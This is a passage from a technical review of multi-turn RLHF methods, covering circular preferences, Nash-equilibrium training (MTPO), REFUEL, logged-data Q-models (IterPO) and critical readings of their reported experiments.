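$$r_{\text{brisk}} - r_{\text{careful}} = 0.69, \qquad r_{\text{careful}} - r_{\text{expl}} = 0.69, \qquad r_{\text{expl}} - r_{\text{brisk}} = 0.69.$$

The left-hand sides add up to zero and the right-hand sides to 2.08.

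A reward model trained on such data will still produce scores, but they depend on which pairs raters compared. If raters compared each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three styles the same score and predicts that either style in a pair wins 50% of the time. If they never compared explanatory with brisk, the best fit scores brisk 1.39 above explanatory and predicts that brisk wins 80% of the time, although it actually loses two times in three.

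Equal scores are also unstable. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that noise in the data breaks the tie, and that a tiny difference in reward can lead to an entirely different policy. If noise puts the brisk style's score 0.05 above the other two and the KL penalty has weight $\beta = 0.01$, a policy that began with equal probabilities ends up brisk in about 99% of conversations. An explanatory chatbot would then be preferred to it in about two-thirds of comparisons.

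As *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) puts the general problem, any target that settles on one option has to break the circle somewhere. A policy can avoid this by mixing. Let it be brisk, careful and explanatory with probabilities $b$, $c$ and $e$. An explanatory opponent beats this mixture with probability

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\,b + \tfrac{1}{3}\,c + \tfrac{1}{2}\,e = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{6}(b - c),$$

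which is more than half whenever $b$ is larger than $c$. The same calculation for the other two styles shows that no opponent has an edge only if $b = c = e = 1/3$. Against the equal mixture, every style wins exactly half the time.

With the equal mixture, Anna, Ben and Carla each get their favourite style in only a third of their conversations. A chatbot could do better for all three by working out during the conversation which of them it is talking to.

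### A game between two policies

Write $P(\tau \succ \tau')$ for the probability that the judge prefers conversation $\tau$ to conversation $\tau'$, and $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ for its average when policy $\pi$ produces the first and $\pi'$ the second. Lang and colleagues look for

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

The formula describes a game in which an opponent sees the policy $\pi$ and responds with the policy that beats it most often. The best $\pi$ is the one that wins most often against this opponent. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Because the two players have the same options and one's win is the other's loss, both can use the same policy, and each wins half the time. No other policy beats this one more than half the time, but some may draw with it, as the three pure styles do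 with the equal mixture. Lang and colleagues therefore overstate the result slightly when they describe it as a policy preferred over any other. Other papers call this solution a minimax winner or, as in *Back to Blackwell* (2026), a von Neumann winner.

Both players also pay the usual KL penalty:

$$P_\beta(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

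Lang and colleagues prove that this version of the game has exactly one equilibrium. The penalty also limits how far the equilibrium can be from the reference policy. A policy can raise its win rate against the reference by at most one half, from 50% to 100%, so the penalty for moving further than $1/(2\beta)$ from the reference, measured over the whole conversation, would exceed any possible gain.

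### What a reply is worth against an opponent

To train single replies for this game, Lang and colleagues need a Q-value, but there is no longer a reward to predict. They use the chance of winning the comparison:

$$Q_\beta^{\pi,\pi'}(s_k, y_k) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\Big[P(\tau \succ \pi') - \beta \sum_{j=k}^{T} \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})[s_j] \;\Big|\; s_k, y_k\Big].$$

Here $P(\tau \succ \pi')$ is the chance that the finished conversation beats one produced by the opponent $\pi'$, and the sum is the penalty for the remaining turns. The Q-value depends on both policies because a conversation is judged only by comparison with one from the opponent.

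The opponent's conversation starts from the beginning, even when the model is choosing its sixth reply. Lang and colleagues admit that this looks odd, and the circle of styles shows why it matters. Suppose that by turn six only a brisk or a careful ending is still possible, and that the opponent's conversations are all explanatory. A judge comparing just the two endings would prefer the brisk one. But careful beats explanatory with probability 2/3, while brisk beats it with probability only 1/3. Ignoring the penalty, the Q-values are therefore 0.67 for careful and 0.33 for brisk, the reverse of the judge's ranking.

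### Playing against itself

Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), the main algorithm of Lang and colleagues, uses the current policy as its own opponent. At update $n$, it computes the Q-values of the policy $\pi_n$ against $\pi_n$ and sets

$$\pi_{n+1}(y \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid s)^{\beta\eta_n}\; \pi_n(y \mid s)^{1-\beta\eta_n}\; e^{\eta_n Q_\beta^{\pi_n,\pi_n}(s,y)}.$$

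Each update blends the current policy with the reference policy, then raises the probability of replies that tend to win against the current policy. The learning rate $\eta_n = 2/(\beta(n+2))$ shrinks as training goes on. With $\beta = 0.1$, the 98th update has $\eta = 0.2$, so the blend gives the current policy a weight of 0.98 and the reference policy 0.02. The gap of 1/3 between the careful and brisk endings then multiplies the odds of careful over brisk by about 1.07.

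The opponent changes with every update. If the policy becomes too brisk, explanatory replies start to win, so their Q-values rise and the next updates favour them. The policy might go on chasing itself around the circle, and in some related algorithms it does. Swamy and colleagues, for example, have a guarantee only for the average of all the policies produced during training. In MTPO the repeated pull towards the reference damps the swings, and the latest policy itself converges:

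$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta \,\|\, \pi_n) \;\le\; \frac{32\,T\,C^2}{\beta^2\,(n+1)},$$

where $\pi^*_\beta$ is the equilibrium, $T$ the number of turns and $C$ a bound on the size of the Q-values. At the equilibrium, the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{Q/\beta}$. This is the same form as the solution behind DPO, except that the Q-value depends on the policy it defines.

The theorem assumes that a computer can store a separate probability for every reply in every possible transcript and has the exact Q-values. It also assumes that the judge's preferences and the user's behaviour stay fixed. Under these assumptions, it shows that the method approaches the right solution, but it doesn't give a realistic estimate of training time. For ten turns and $\beta = 0.01$, one of the values Lang and colleagues tried, the bound falls below 1 only after about 3.2 million updates, even with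 $C = 1$, whereas they trained their models for 50,000 steps.

The version for language models replaces the table with neural networks. For each starting prompt, the policy produces two conversations, and a preference model estimates the chance that one beats the other. As in PPO, a second network predicts the value of each transcript. Lang and colleagues simplified the update by dropping the term that keeps each policy close to the previous one, and relied on the pull towards the reference for stability.

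They also tested a variant, MTPO-τ, in which the policy that plays both sides is a mixture of the current policy and the reference. (Here τ is a mixing weight, not a trajectory.) The variant has a similar guarantee but needs an additional policy during training. The mixture produces more varied conversations. Lang and colleagues suspect this helps because a policy tends to become predictable, and it learns little from comparing two nearly identical conversations.

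### The same training with a fixed reward

Multi-turn RLHF, as Lang and colleagues define it, differs from MTPO in one term of the Q-value. It trains a Bradley-Terry reward model on the same comparisons of whole conversations and uses the model's score $r(\tau)$ in place of $P(\tau \succ \pi')$. The update rule and the form of the convergence bound stay the same, but the policy now converges to the one with the highest penalised reward.

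The reward model scores every conversation on the same scale throughout training, however good the policy has become. MTPO instead uses a preference model to compare each conversation with what the current policy produces. The conversations used for comparison therefore change as the policy improves, but the preference model was trained on conversations sampled before this training began. Like the reward model, it can be wrong about the new kinds of conversation that training leads to.

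### Education Dialogue

Lang and colleagues built a test called Education Dialogue, in which the policy plays a teacher covering a topic such as photosynthesis or the Cold War. The student prefers to learn in a certain way, for instance through hands-on activities, and may become rude or anxious if the teacher uses a different approach. The teacher does not know this preference in advance and, like the tenant's chatbot, has to find it out.

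Lang and colleagues used Google's Gemini Ultra to generate example conversations, then fine-tuned small T5 language models on them to play the teacher and the student. Gemini Ultra also supplied the preference labels. No person judged the conversations used for training, although the paper's title includes "human feedback".

The comparison methods include single-turn RLHF with a judge model that considers how the conversation will continue. Given the conversation so far and two possible next replies, Gemini chose "which response will lead to a better interaction" if the teacher and student carried on. This is a fairer test than using a judge that considers only the reply itself. Each entry in the results below is the percentage of comparisons won by the first method, based on 1,000 pairs of conversations judged by Gemini Ultra.

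| Comparison | 770M parameters | 3B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 54.8 | 82.0 |
| MTPO-τ against single-turn RLHF | 72.3 | 93.1 or 95.1 |
| MTPO-τ against multi-turn RLHF | 71.2 | 86.1 |

One cell has two values because the published table has an error. It gives MTPO-τ 95.1% of the wins and single-turn RLHF 6.9%, which add up to 102%, while all the other pairs add up to 100%. The conclusion is the same with either value.

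For the smaller model, judging whole conversations made little difference when training used a fixed reward. The 54.8% could easily be chance, because multi-turn RLHF's results varied by about six points from run to run in a larger comparison with three training runs per method. Most of the smaller model's gain came with the switch from a reward to direct preferences. Both changes helped the larger model a great deal.

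The larger comparison used a cheaper judge, Flan-T5 XL, and the margins were narrower. MTPO-τ won 64.6% of the time against single-turn RLHF and 58.8% against multi-turn RLHF. The comparison also included a single-turn method in which the judge didn't have to predict how the conversation would go. Lang and colleagues continued the conversation from both replies and had the judge compare the finished results. RLHF with these labels won only 48.5% of the time against RLHF with the judge's predictions, so poor prediction can hardly be the whole reason single-turn training did worse.

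Lang and colleagues offer two other explanations. Continuations show how a reply works out under the policy that generated them, and this information becomes outdated as the policy improves. Single-turn labels also compare only replies that share a history, so they cannot show that the conversation went wrong earlier. Both explanations fit the result, but continuations also vary a lot by chance, which would weaken the labels too.

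Learning directly from preferences did not help by itself. In single-turn training, Nash-MD, an earlier algorithm that also seeks an equilibrium, had a win rate of only 37.2% against RLHF when both learned from the judge's guesses. Lang and colleagues think Nash-MD did worse because inaccurate labels moved it further from the starting policy.

### What the judge rewarded

The judge was instructed to look for clear and enthusiastic teaching, active participation and a student who feels free to ask questions and challenge ideas. In the instructions, the student's understanding of the topic comes up only in a statement that other things matter as well, and the accuracy of the teacher's facts doesn't come up at all. In one of the sample conversations that Lang and colleagues print, the teacher lists the Central Powers of the First World War as Germany, Austria-Hungary and "Ottoman Russia", and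 the student later says that they understand. A high win rate therefore means that Gemini preferred the lessons. Finding out whether the lessons taught more would require testing the student's knowledge, and even that result would be hard to interpret with a simulated student.

The same model also supplied the training labels and the final verdicts. Lang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their test aims to match Gemini's preferences, for which human ratings would be only a proxy. This is reasonable for comparing algorithms, since they all had the same goal, but it doesn't show whether people would prefer the results by a similar margin.

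*Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) reused Education Dialogue with a more specific judge. It used one prompt to judge which teacher adapted better to the student's preferred style and another to judge which conversation was better overall. This at least separates finding out what the student wants from being pleasant, though both judgments still come from a language model.

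The models were small even by 2024 standards, and Lang and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. Win rates jumped when model size increased from 770 million to 3 billion parameters, which suggests that size matters, but two sizes are too few to predict the results for a current assistant.

### Selling a car

The second experiment uses Car Dealer, an existing test environment in which the policy plays a dealer who tries to sell a car to a simulated customer for as much as possible. The reward is an objective measure of success, the sale price, which a language model extracts from the finished conversation. To train MTPO, Lang and colleagues turned prices into preferences with the Bradley-Terry formula, so that the conversation with the higher price was more likely to be preferred. The table shows the average reward over five training runs, with 95% confidence intervals of ±0.2 to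 ±0.3.

| Source of feedback | Reward-based training | MTPO |
|---|---|---|
| Exact prices, or exact preferences computed from them | 58.4 | 57.1 |
| Model learned from preference data | 53.2 | 58.6 |

MTPO with a learned preference model did as well as ordinary reinforcement learning that used the prices directly, although a comparison carries less information than a price. Multi-turn RLHF with a learned reward model scored about five points lower.

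This result also counts against the simplest explanation for MTPO's success, which is that it can handle preferences that no single score can describe. The preferences in Car Dealer come from prices, so they cannot be circular and a single score describes them perfectly, yet MTPO still beat RLHF by 5.4 points. Lang and colleagues suggest that a preference model works better than a reward model on unfamiliar conversations. A similar effect may also explain part of the gain in Education Dialogue. But MTPO also did slightly better with a learned preference model than with exact preferences, even though errors in the model should make results worse. Differences of a point or two here are probably weak evidence about the quality of the feedback.

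### How often judges go in circles

If circular preferences are rare, the equilibrium offers little in practice that a good score can't. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often they occurred when two language models compared single replies. Given an instruction and replies from three other models, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences did not follow a consistent order in about 4 to 8% of cases, compared with 21 to 23% for the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. Part of the cause was a bias towards replies in a particular position, first or second. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions and corrected for position, they found no circular preferences among the 20 models they compared.

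GPT-4-Turbo's rate was highest when all three models were about equally good. This is roughly the situation in self-play, where both conversations come from the same policy, so circles may be more common in training than in comparisons of very different models.

The Flan-T5 judge's verdicts in Education Dialogue contain no circle either, so they put all eight methods in a consistent order. But they do not fit a single scale well. Against the starting model, which had only learned to imitate the example conversations, single-turn RLHF won 83.6% of the time and multi-turn RLHF won 78.8%. On a Bradley-Terry scale, multi-turn RLHF should then win only 42% of the time against single-turn RLHF, but it won 60.1%. This mismatch shows that win rates against a common opponent are an unreliable way to rank two methods. It does not prove that scores fail, because averages over many conversations can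 behave like this even if each conversation has a score.

Choosing among finished replies, without any training, tests the value of pairwise preferences more directly. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) drew 128 replies per prompt from one model. Choosing by the equilibrium of pairwise preferences gave a win rate of 68.0%, four points higher than choosing the reply with the best Bradley-Terry reward. A random reply had a win rate of 47.0%. So for single replies, the gain from using pairwise preferences instead of reward scores is small compared with the gain from selecting at all.

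### Later methods

In *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025) keep the game between policies but have the judge compare the two conversations after every turn, and add up the results. More frequent feedback makes it easier to see which replies were good, but it can also bring back the short-sightedness that comparing whole conversations was meant to remove. Suppose the conversation in which the chatbot asks the tenant a question has a 30% chance of being preferred after the first turn and a 60% chance at the end. Its total over the two comparisons is 0.9, against 1.1 for the conversation that starts with a letter, so training favours the letter, whereas comparing only the finished conversations would favour the question.

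Wu and colleagues prove that one of their algorithms, OMPO, approaches the equilibrium faster than earlier methods, including MTPO. Halving the remaining error requires about doubling the number of updates with OMPO, and quadrupling it with the earlier methods. On a benchmark of multi-turn conversations judged by GPT-4o mini, OMPO raised the score of a model with 7 billion parameters from 6.22 to 6.78 out of 10. The best result from a method trained on comparisons of complete conversations was 6.58.

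In their experiment on conversations, though, Wu and colleagues saved computation by estimating a reply's value from the comparison at that turn alone. When they included later turns, the win rate was slightly higher in the first two rounds of training and about the same by the third. The experiment therefore supports frequent comparisons but gives little evidence that considering later turns helped.

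Other researchers use comparisons mainly because scores become too coarse. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on open-ended tasks such as planning a trip, in which the model calls software tools over many steps. As the model improved, a judge that scored each attempt separately gave nearly all of them between 0.8 and 0.9, and the differences were no larger than the judge's noise. GRPO magnifies this noise because it divides by the spread of the scores.

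Zhang and colleagues instead hold a knockout tournament between the attempts. With 16 attempts, comparing every pair would take 120 comparisons. Their method compares 15 of the attempts with a reference attempt to set the seeding, then plays 15 knockout matches. They report that this is almost as accurate. *ArenaFlow* (2026) builds on this method and gives the winner a reward of 1, the last-placed attempt 0 and the others evenly spaced values in between. Like a score, such a ranking cannot represent a circle. The method still did better than training on separate scores, which is further evidence that comparisons help for reasons unrelated to circles. The loss of resolution could also affect a reward model in Education Dialogue once all the lessons are fairly good, although Lang and colleagues did not test for it.

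Colaço Carr and colleagues extend the theory to interactions with no fixed end. Their judge compares single moments from two interactions, and a policy is good if its moments win on average over the long run. They prove that the best policy needs only the current state, and that computing it exactly is in the same complexity class as solving an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. They tested a practical version on 13 simulated robot tasks, most of them up to 2,048 steps long, and conclude that it learns more efficiently than the method of Swamy and colleagues. The evidence they summarize is weaker than that, since in 12 of the 13 tasks their method's confidence interval was either higher than the other method's or overlapped it. In a conversation, the current state is the whole transcript, which never repeats, so applying their averages would require some compact summary of what has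 happened so far.

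## Estimating what one reply contributes to the outcome

A finished conversation gets one score, but training has to adjust each reply in it. Suppose a tenant's conversation with a chatbot lasts five turns and a reward model scores it 0.8 out of 1. The chatbot asked a useful question at turn one, wrote a good letter at turn two and misstated a deadline at turn four. Ideally, training would make the question and the letter more likely and the mistake less likely. Working out how much each reply contributed to the score is called credit assignment.

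The simplest method is to give every reply the conversation's final score. If the chatbot could hold the same conversation many times, the average final score after a certain reply would be that reply's Q-value. But final scores also vary for other reasons, such as a later mistake or an impatient tenant. In the earlier example, asking the tenant a question was worth 0.90 and answering at once was worth 0.84. If other causes give the final scores a standard deviation of 0.3, it takes about 200 conversations with each reply before the gap of 0.06 is twice its standard error. All 400 conversations would have to share the same transcript up to that reply, and a real transcript hardly ever occurs twice.

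*Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) compares shared and separate credit for an agent with two turns, one to call a search tool and one to answer a question. Trained with GRPO on the outcome alone, the agent learned neither to search nor to answer correctly. When training added rewards for the search step but gave both turns the same combined score, the agent gave the exact answer 33% of the time. When each turn received its own credit, the figure rose to 50%. A program can check whether a search worked, but no comparable check exists for a question to a tenant, so the methods below have to estimate each turn's credit from the final reward.

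### Predicting the value of a transcript

Actor-critic methods train a second network, the critic, alongside the policy, which is the actor. The critic predicts the value $V(s_k)$ of each transcript, and a reply's credit is the change in value that follows it:

$$\delta_k = r_k + \gamma V(s_{k+1}) - V(s_k).$$

Here $r_k$ is zero until the conversation ends, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Suppose $\gamma = 1$ and the critic predicts 0.70 before the chatbot's question and 0.85 after the tenant has answered it. The question immediately gets a credit of 0.15. If the prediction falls from 0.90 to 0.80 after the misstated deadline, that reply gets −0.10, even though the conversation went well overall.

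PPO normally assigns credit token by token. ArCHer, a method from 2024, instead trains a critic to estimate the value of whole replies, then uses token-level training to teach the policy to write replies with high estimated value. *A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) presents ArCHer as a response to single-turn reinforcement learning's failure to assign credit across turns. But according to *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), ArCHer trains several critic networks and needs careful tuning to stay stable. Its critics learn partly from their own predictions for later turns, so an error at one turn can spread to others.

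In *CAPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) defend critics for long tasks because a critic can tell good decisions from bad ones within a single attempt, whereas ordinary GRPO gives them all the same credit. Their results suggest that having a critic is not enough. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, PPO did slightly better than GRPO on two of three question-answering tests, but it completed only 67% of familiar household tasks in a text-based simulation, against 74% for GRPO. CAPO, which assigns credit to each complete action instead of each token, did better than the methods they compared it with. But search engines and simulated households respond more predictably than people, so a critic's task is easier there than in a conversation.

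### Covariate shift

A critic helps determine which reply deserves credit, but choosing which transcripts to train on is a separate problem. The common shortcut for multi-turn data is to train only on the last reply of a stored conversation, as in single-turn RLHF. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, point out that this causes covariate shift, a mismatch between the conversation histories in training and those in use.

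In the stored conversations, another chatbot may have asked the tenant about earlier complaints at turn one, and the model in training learns to write a good letter from the answer. In use, the model has to write turn one itself. If it guesses instead of asking, by turn three its context contains a wrong draft and a message from an annoyed tenant, a situation the stored data never contained. Its next reply is then likely to be worse, which makes the transcript even less familiar. Robots that learn by imitating an expert have the same problem once they deviate from what the expert did.

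The transcript $s_k$ comes from a distribution $d_k^{\text{data}}$ during training, but from $d_k^{\pi}$ in use, which depends on the policy's own earlier replies. Low error on $d_k^{\text{data}}$ does not guarantee good behaviour on $d_k^{\pi}$. More stored conversations of the same kind would not help, because the mismatch does not come from a shortage of data. The direct remedy is on-policy data, meaning conversations generated with the current policy, and new ones are needed as the policy changes during training.

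### REFUEL: two endings from the same turn

Gao and colleagues combine on-policy data with a way to estimate a reply's effect without a critic. Their method, REFUEL (a contraction of "regressing the relative future"), repeats these steps:

1. The current policy $\pi_n$ talks to a simulated user until the conversation ends.
2. The program picks a turn $k$ at random and returns to the transcript $s_k$ as it stood before the model replied.
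3. The policy writes a second reply, and it and the simulated user continue to the end again.
4. A reward model scores both finished conversations.
5. Training shifts the probabilities of the two replies at turn $k$ according to the difference in final reward.

A language model can easily return to an earlier turn because it only needs the partial transcript as its context, whereas resetting a robot to an earlier state is hard. The simulated user must also restart from the same point, without any information from the first continuation.

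The last step uses the algebra behind DPO. In each round, the aim is a policy with high Q-values that stays close to $\pi_n$, and the solution is again $\pi_{n+1} \propto \pi_n\, e^{\eta Q}$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Taking logarithms for the two replies $y_k$ and $y_k'$ and subtracting gives

$$\underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_{n+1}(y_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_n(y_k \mid s_k)} - \log\frac{\pi_{n+1}(y_k' \mid s_k)}{\pi_n(y_k' \mid s_k)}}_{\Delta} = \eta\,\big[Q^{\pi_n}(s_k, y_k) - Q^{\pi_n}(s_k, y_k')\big].$$

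The normalising terms cancel because both replies follow the same transcript. The two conversations go different ways afterwards, but the left-hand side contains only the replies at turn $k$, and everything later enters through the Q-values. The Q-values are unknown. However, the final reward of a rollout equals the Q-value on average, so Gao and colleagues put the two observed rewards in their place and minimise the squared error:

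$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REFUEL}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\Delta - \big[R(\tau) - R(\tau')\big]\Big)^2\Big].$$

Suppose the conversation in which the chatbot asks the tenant a question scores 0.8 and the one in which it writes a letter at once scores 0.5. With $\eta = 2$, the target for $\Delta$ is $2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$. Reaching this target would multiply the odds of the question over the letter by $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.82. If both replies were equally likely before, the question would then have about 65% of their combined probability. REFUEL uses the size of the gap between the scores, whereas DPO would use only which conversation was better.

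One pair of endings can be misleading, because a second attempt might give the question 0.4 and the letter 0.6, for a target of −0.4. The best fit to both targets is their average, 0.1, which multiplies the odds by only 1.11. In practice, the same two replies hardly ever come up again, so the averaging happens across similar transcripts and depends on the model generalising between them.

Comparing two endings of one conversation removes some noise. A difficult tenant or a mistake before turn $k$ affects both scores and drops out of the difference. Chance events after turn $k$ remain, and they add noise twice because each ending has its own. If each ending's score varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 and the true gap between the replies is 0.06, the better reply gets the higher score in only about 56% of pairs.

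Gao and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Take any comparison policy $\pi^*$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average squared error of the regression. After $N$ rounds on conversations of $T$ turns, at least one of the policies produced falls short of $\pi^*$ by no more than a constant times

$$T\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N}} + T\sqrt{C_s\, C_y\, \varepsilon}.$$

$C_s$ and $C_y$ measure coverage. $C_s$ is the largest ratio between how often $\pi^*$ reaches a transcript and how often the policies in training do, and $C_y$ is the same ratio for replies. If $\pi^*$ always asks the tenant a question and the model in training asks once in a hundred conversations, $C_y$ is at least 100, which makes the second term ten times larger. If the model never asks, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this kind do not explore strategically. The model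 must already ask a question occasionally for REFUEL to learn that asking improves the outcome.

### How REFUEL did, turn by turn

For the main experiment, Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B in two rounds, using opening prompts from UltraInteract, a collection of reasoning and general chat tasks. Llama-3.1-70B played the user for up to five turns. GPT-4 then compared each model's conversations with those of the original Llama-3-8B on 500 test prompts. The table gives win rates in per cent.

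| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |
| Llama-3-8B with REFUEL | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.8 | 57.8 | 52.4 | 55.2 | 54.0 | 55.4 |

REFUEL did better than the much larger model at turns four and five, the result Gao and colleagues emphasise, but worse at turns one to three and on average. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about four points, so leads of 4.2 and 3.2 points are weak evidence. REFUEL was also trained with Llama-3.1-70B as its user, the same user as in the test. Llama-3.1-8B, a newer release of the same size without REFUEL, came within about a point of REFUEL on average.

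The comparison with other training methods is more useful, because it separates the effect of on-policy histories from the effect of looking ahead. REFUEL uses the same regression as REBEL, an earlier single-turn method, and Gao and colleagues ran REBEL with different kinds of data. These are the average win rates:

| What training adjusts | Stored histories | The model's own histories |
|---|---|---|
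| Only the last reply | 51.5 | 54.2 |
| A reply at any turn, by its effect on the final score | 54.2 | 56.6 (REFUEL) |

Each change adds about two and a half points, with or without the other. At turn five, using the model's own histories matters more, raising the win rate of last-reply training from 48.4% to 57.8%, close to REFUEL's 58.6%. This fits the covariate shift explanation, since the fifth turn has the longest history and so the most room for stored conversations to differ from the model's own. Gao and colleagues claim that training on the model's own histories consistently beats training on stored ones, but their results for RLOO, another algorithm that scores a reply against other attempts, contradict this. RLOO reached 50.2% when looking ahead from stored histories and 48.0% when training the last reply on its own histories.

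A second experiment took the user's questions from existing datasets, so the model's replies could not change them. REFUEL still came first, with a win rate of 79.6% on UltraInteract against 73.4% for the best alternative. Its advantage there must come from coping better with its own earlier replies, since it could not draw better information out of the user. In the same test, looking ahead from stored histories produced a win rate of 34.4%, well below the untrained model. The same procedure reached 78.6% on a different dataset, and Gao and colleagues do not explain why it failed on UltraInteract.

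The REFUEL experiments did not include PPO because its value network takes too much memory. REFUEL is simpler than an actor-critic method such as PPO, but these experiments cannot show whether it also works better.

### Learning Q-values from logged conversations

REFUEL needs a user who can answer twice from the same transcript, which no real tenant can do. Companies that run chatbots have logs of many real conversations, but each conversation happened only once. Researchers at Meta designed a method for such logs and released it in November 2025 as Iterative PPO. They renamed it Iterative GRPO in *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative RLHF*, and Jiang and colleagues call the newest version IterPO.

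In each round, the company deploys the current policy $\pi$ and records complete conversations with their outcomes. Engineers then train a Q-model, which estimates $Q^\pi$ by predicting the final reward from a transcript and a reply. A five-turn conversation supplies five training examples, one for each reply. Jiang and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.9 per turn, so a reply two turns before a final reward of 0.8 has a target of $0.9^2 \times 0.8 \approx 0.65$. Finally, the engineers train the policy on the logged transcripts with ordinary single-turn GRPO, using the Q-model in place of the reward model. The policy writes several new replies to each transcript and the Q-model scores them, so no user has to respond.

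The Q-model replaces the rater's guess about how a conversation will continue with a prediction learned from conversations recorded in full. It learns only from observed outcomes, whereas ArCHer's critics learn partly from their own predictions. Outcomes are noisier targets than those predictions, but training on them is an ordinary prediction task.

The justification is the policy-improvement theorem, a classic result in reinforcement learning. If a new policy $\pi'$ satisfies

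$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi'(\cdot \mid s)}\big[Q^{\pi}(s,y)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[Q^{\pi}(s,y)\big] \quad \text{for every } s,$$

then $V^{\pi'}(s) \ge V^{\pi}(s)$ for every $s$. The Q-values assume that the old policy will write all the later replies, so it is not obvious that they are a good guide when the new policy will write them. The proof can replace one turn at a time. Suppose the old chatbot asks the tenant a question half the time, so that its value is $0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.84 = 0.87$. A chatbot that asks 80% of the time and then hands over to the old policy is worth 0.888. Using the new policy at the second turn as well cannot lower this, because its choices there are also at least as good by the old Q-values, and the same holds at every later turn.

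The theorem requires exact Q-values. Jiang and colleagues extend it to a Q-model that may be wrong by up to $\epsilon_Q$ anywhere and an optimiser that falls short of the best policy by $\delta_s$ in state $s$. The gain in value at the start of a conversation is then at least

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi) - 2\epsilon_Q - \delta_s\big]}{1-\gamma}.$$

Jiang and colleagues set the KL penalty $\beta$ to zero in their experiments. This expression can then never be positive, so the bound limits the damage but doesn't guarantee any improvement. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and perfect optimisation, an error of only 0.01 in the Q-model would allow a loss of up to 0.2. Large errors are most likely for replies unlike those in the logs, and GRPO searches for replies that score highly. The researchers acknowledge this coverage problem and suggest collecting more varied conversations,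 for instance by telling the model to vary its tone and length. However, data from such a modified policy would need statistical corrections that the basic method avoids.

### Sales and negotiation

Jiang and colleagues have a commercial application in mind. They propose running an A/B test of each new policy, where some customers get the new policy and others the old one, and tracking outcomes such as the number of purchases. The experiments in the Iterative GRPO version use environments modelled on sales conversations. The newest version uses six negotiation games, including selling second-hand goods, dividing a sum of money and agreeing the terms of a job.

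Qwen-2.5-7B played both sides in the main tests. Each of four rounds produced 400 conversations, and Jiang and colleagues repeated the training three times. The table shows the average discounted reward on new scenarios for some of the methods. MT-KTO trains on whether each conversation ended in agreement. "Single-turn GRPO" is IterPO with the discount set to zero, so a reply gets no credit for what happens later.

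| Method | Second-hand sale | Splitting money | Dividing items | Camping supplies | Job offer | Project terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Single-turn GRPO | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| ArCHer | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| MT-KTO | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| IterPO | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

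IterPO came first in five of the six games. In the second-hand sale, single-turn GRPO did almost as well, so credit for later turns added very little. That credit mattered more when the two sides negotiated over several items or terms at once. IterPO also did better than ArCHer in the same five games, although Jiang and colleagues used a version of ArCHer adapted to logged data. A version of ArCHer with the same type of critic as IterPO did even worse.

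These results depend partly on stopping at the right time. Jiang and colleagues report results from the round with the highest training reward, a choice a company could also make in practice. If they had used the last round, IterPO would have scored 0.51 on project terms, below both single-turn GRPO and MT-KTO. When they trained the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, IterPO was clearly ahead in only two games and scored 0.06 on camping supplies. That model rarely reached an agreement before training, and a Q-model cannot learn which replies lead to success from logs with almost no successful conversations.

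The trained models also negotiated differently. The model selling second-hand goods split the difference in 9% of conversations, down from 31%. When dividing items, the model revealed its own valuations less often and made more use of what its partner had said. These changes follow from a reward that counted only the trained side's share and shrank with every turn. Good credit assignment makes a model better at producing whatever the final reward measures, which in the case of a sale price is only the seller's outcome.

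Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested the method in a real deployment. They used a language model to simulate the customers when collecting the logs, but did not use it in the training between rounds.

### Dividing the reward among the turns

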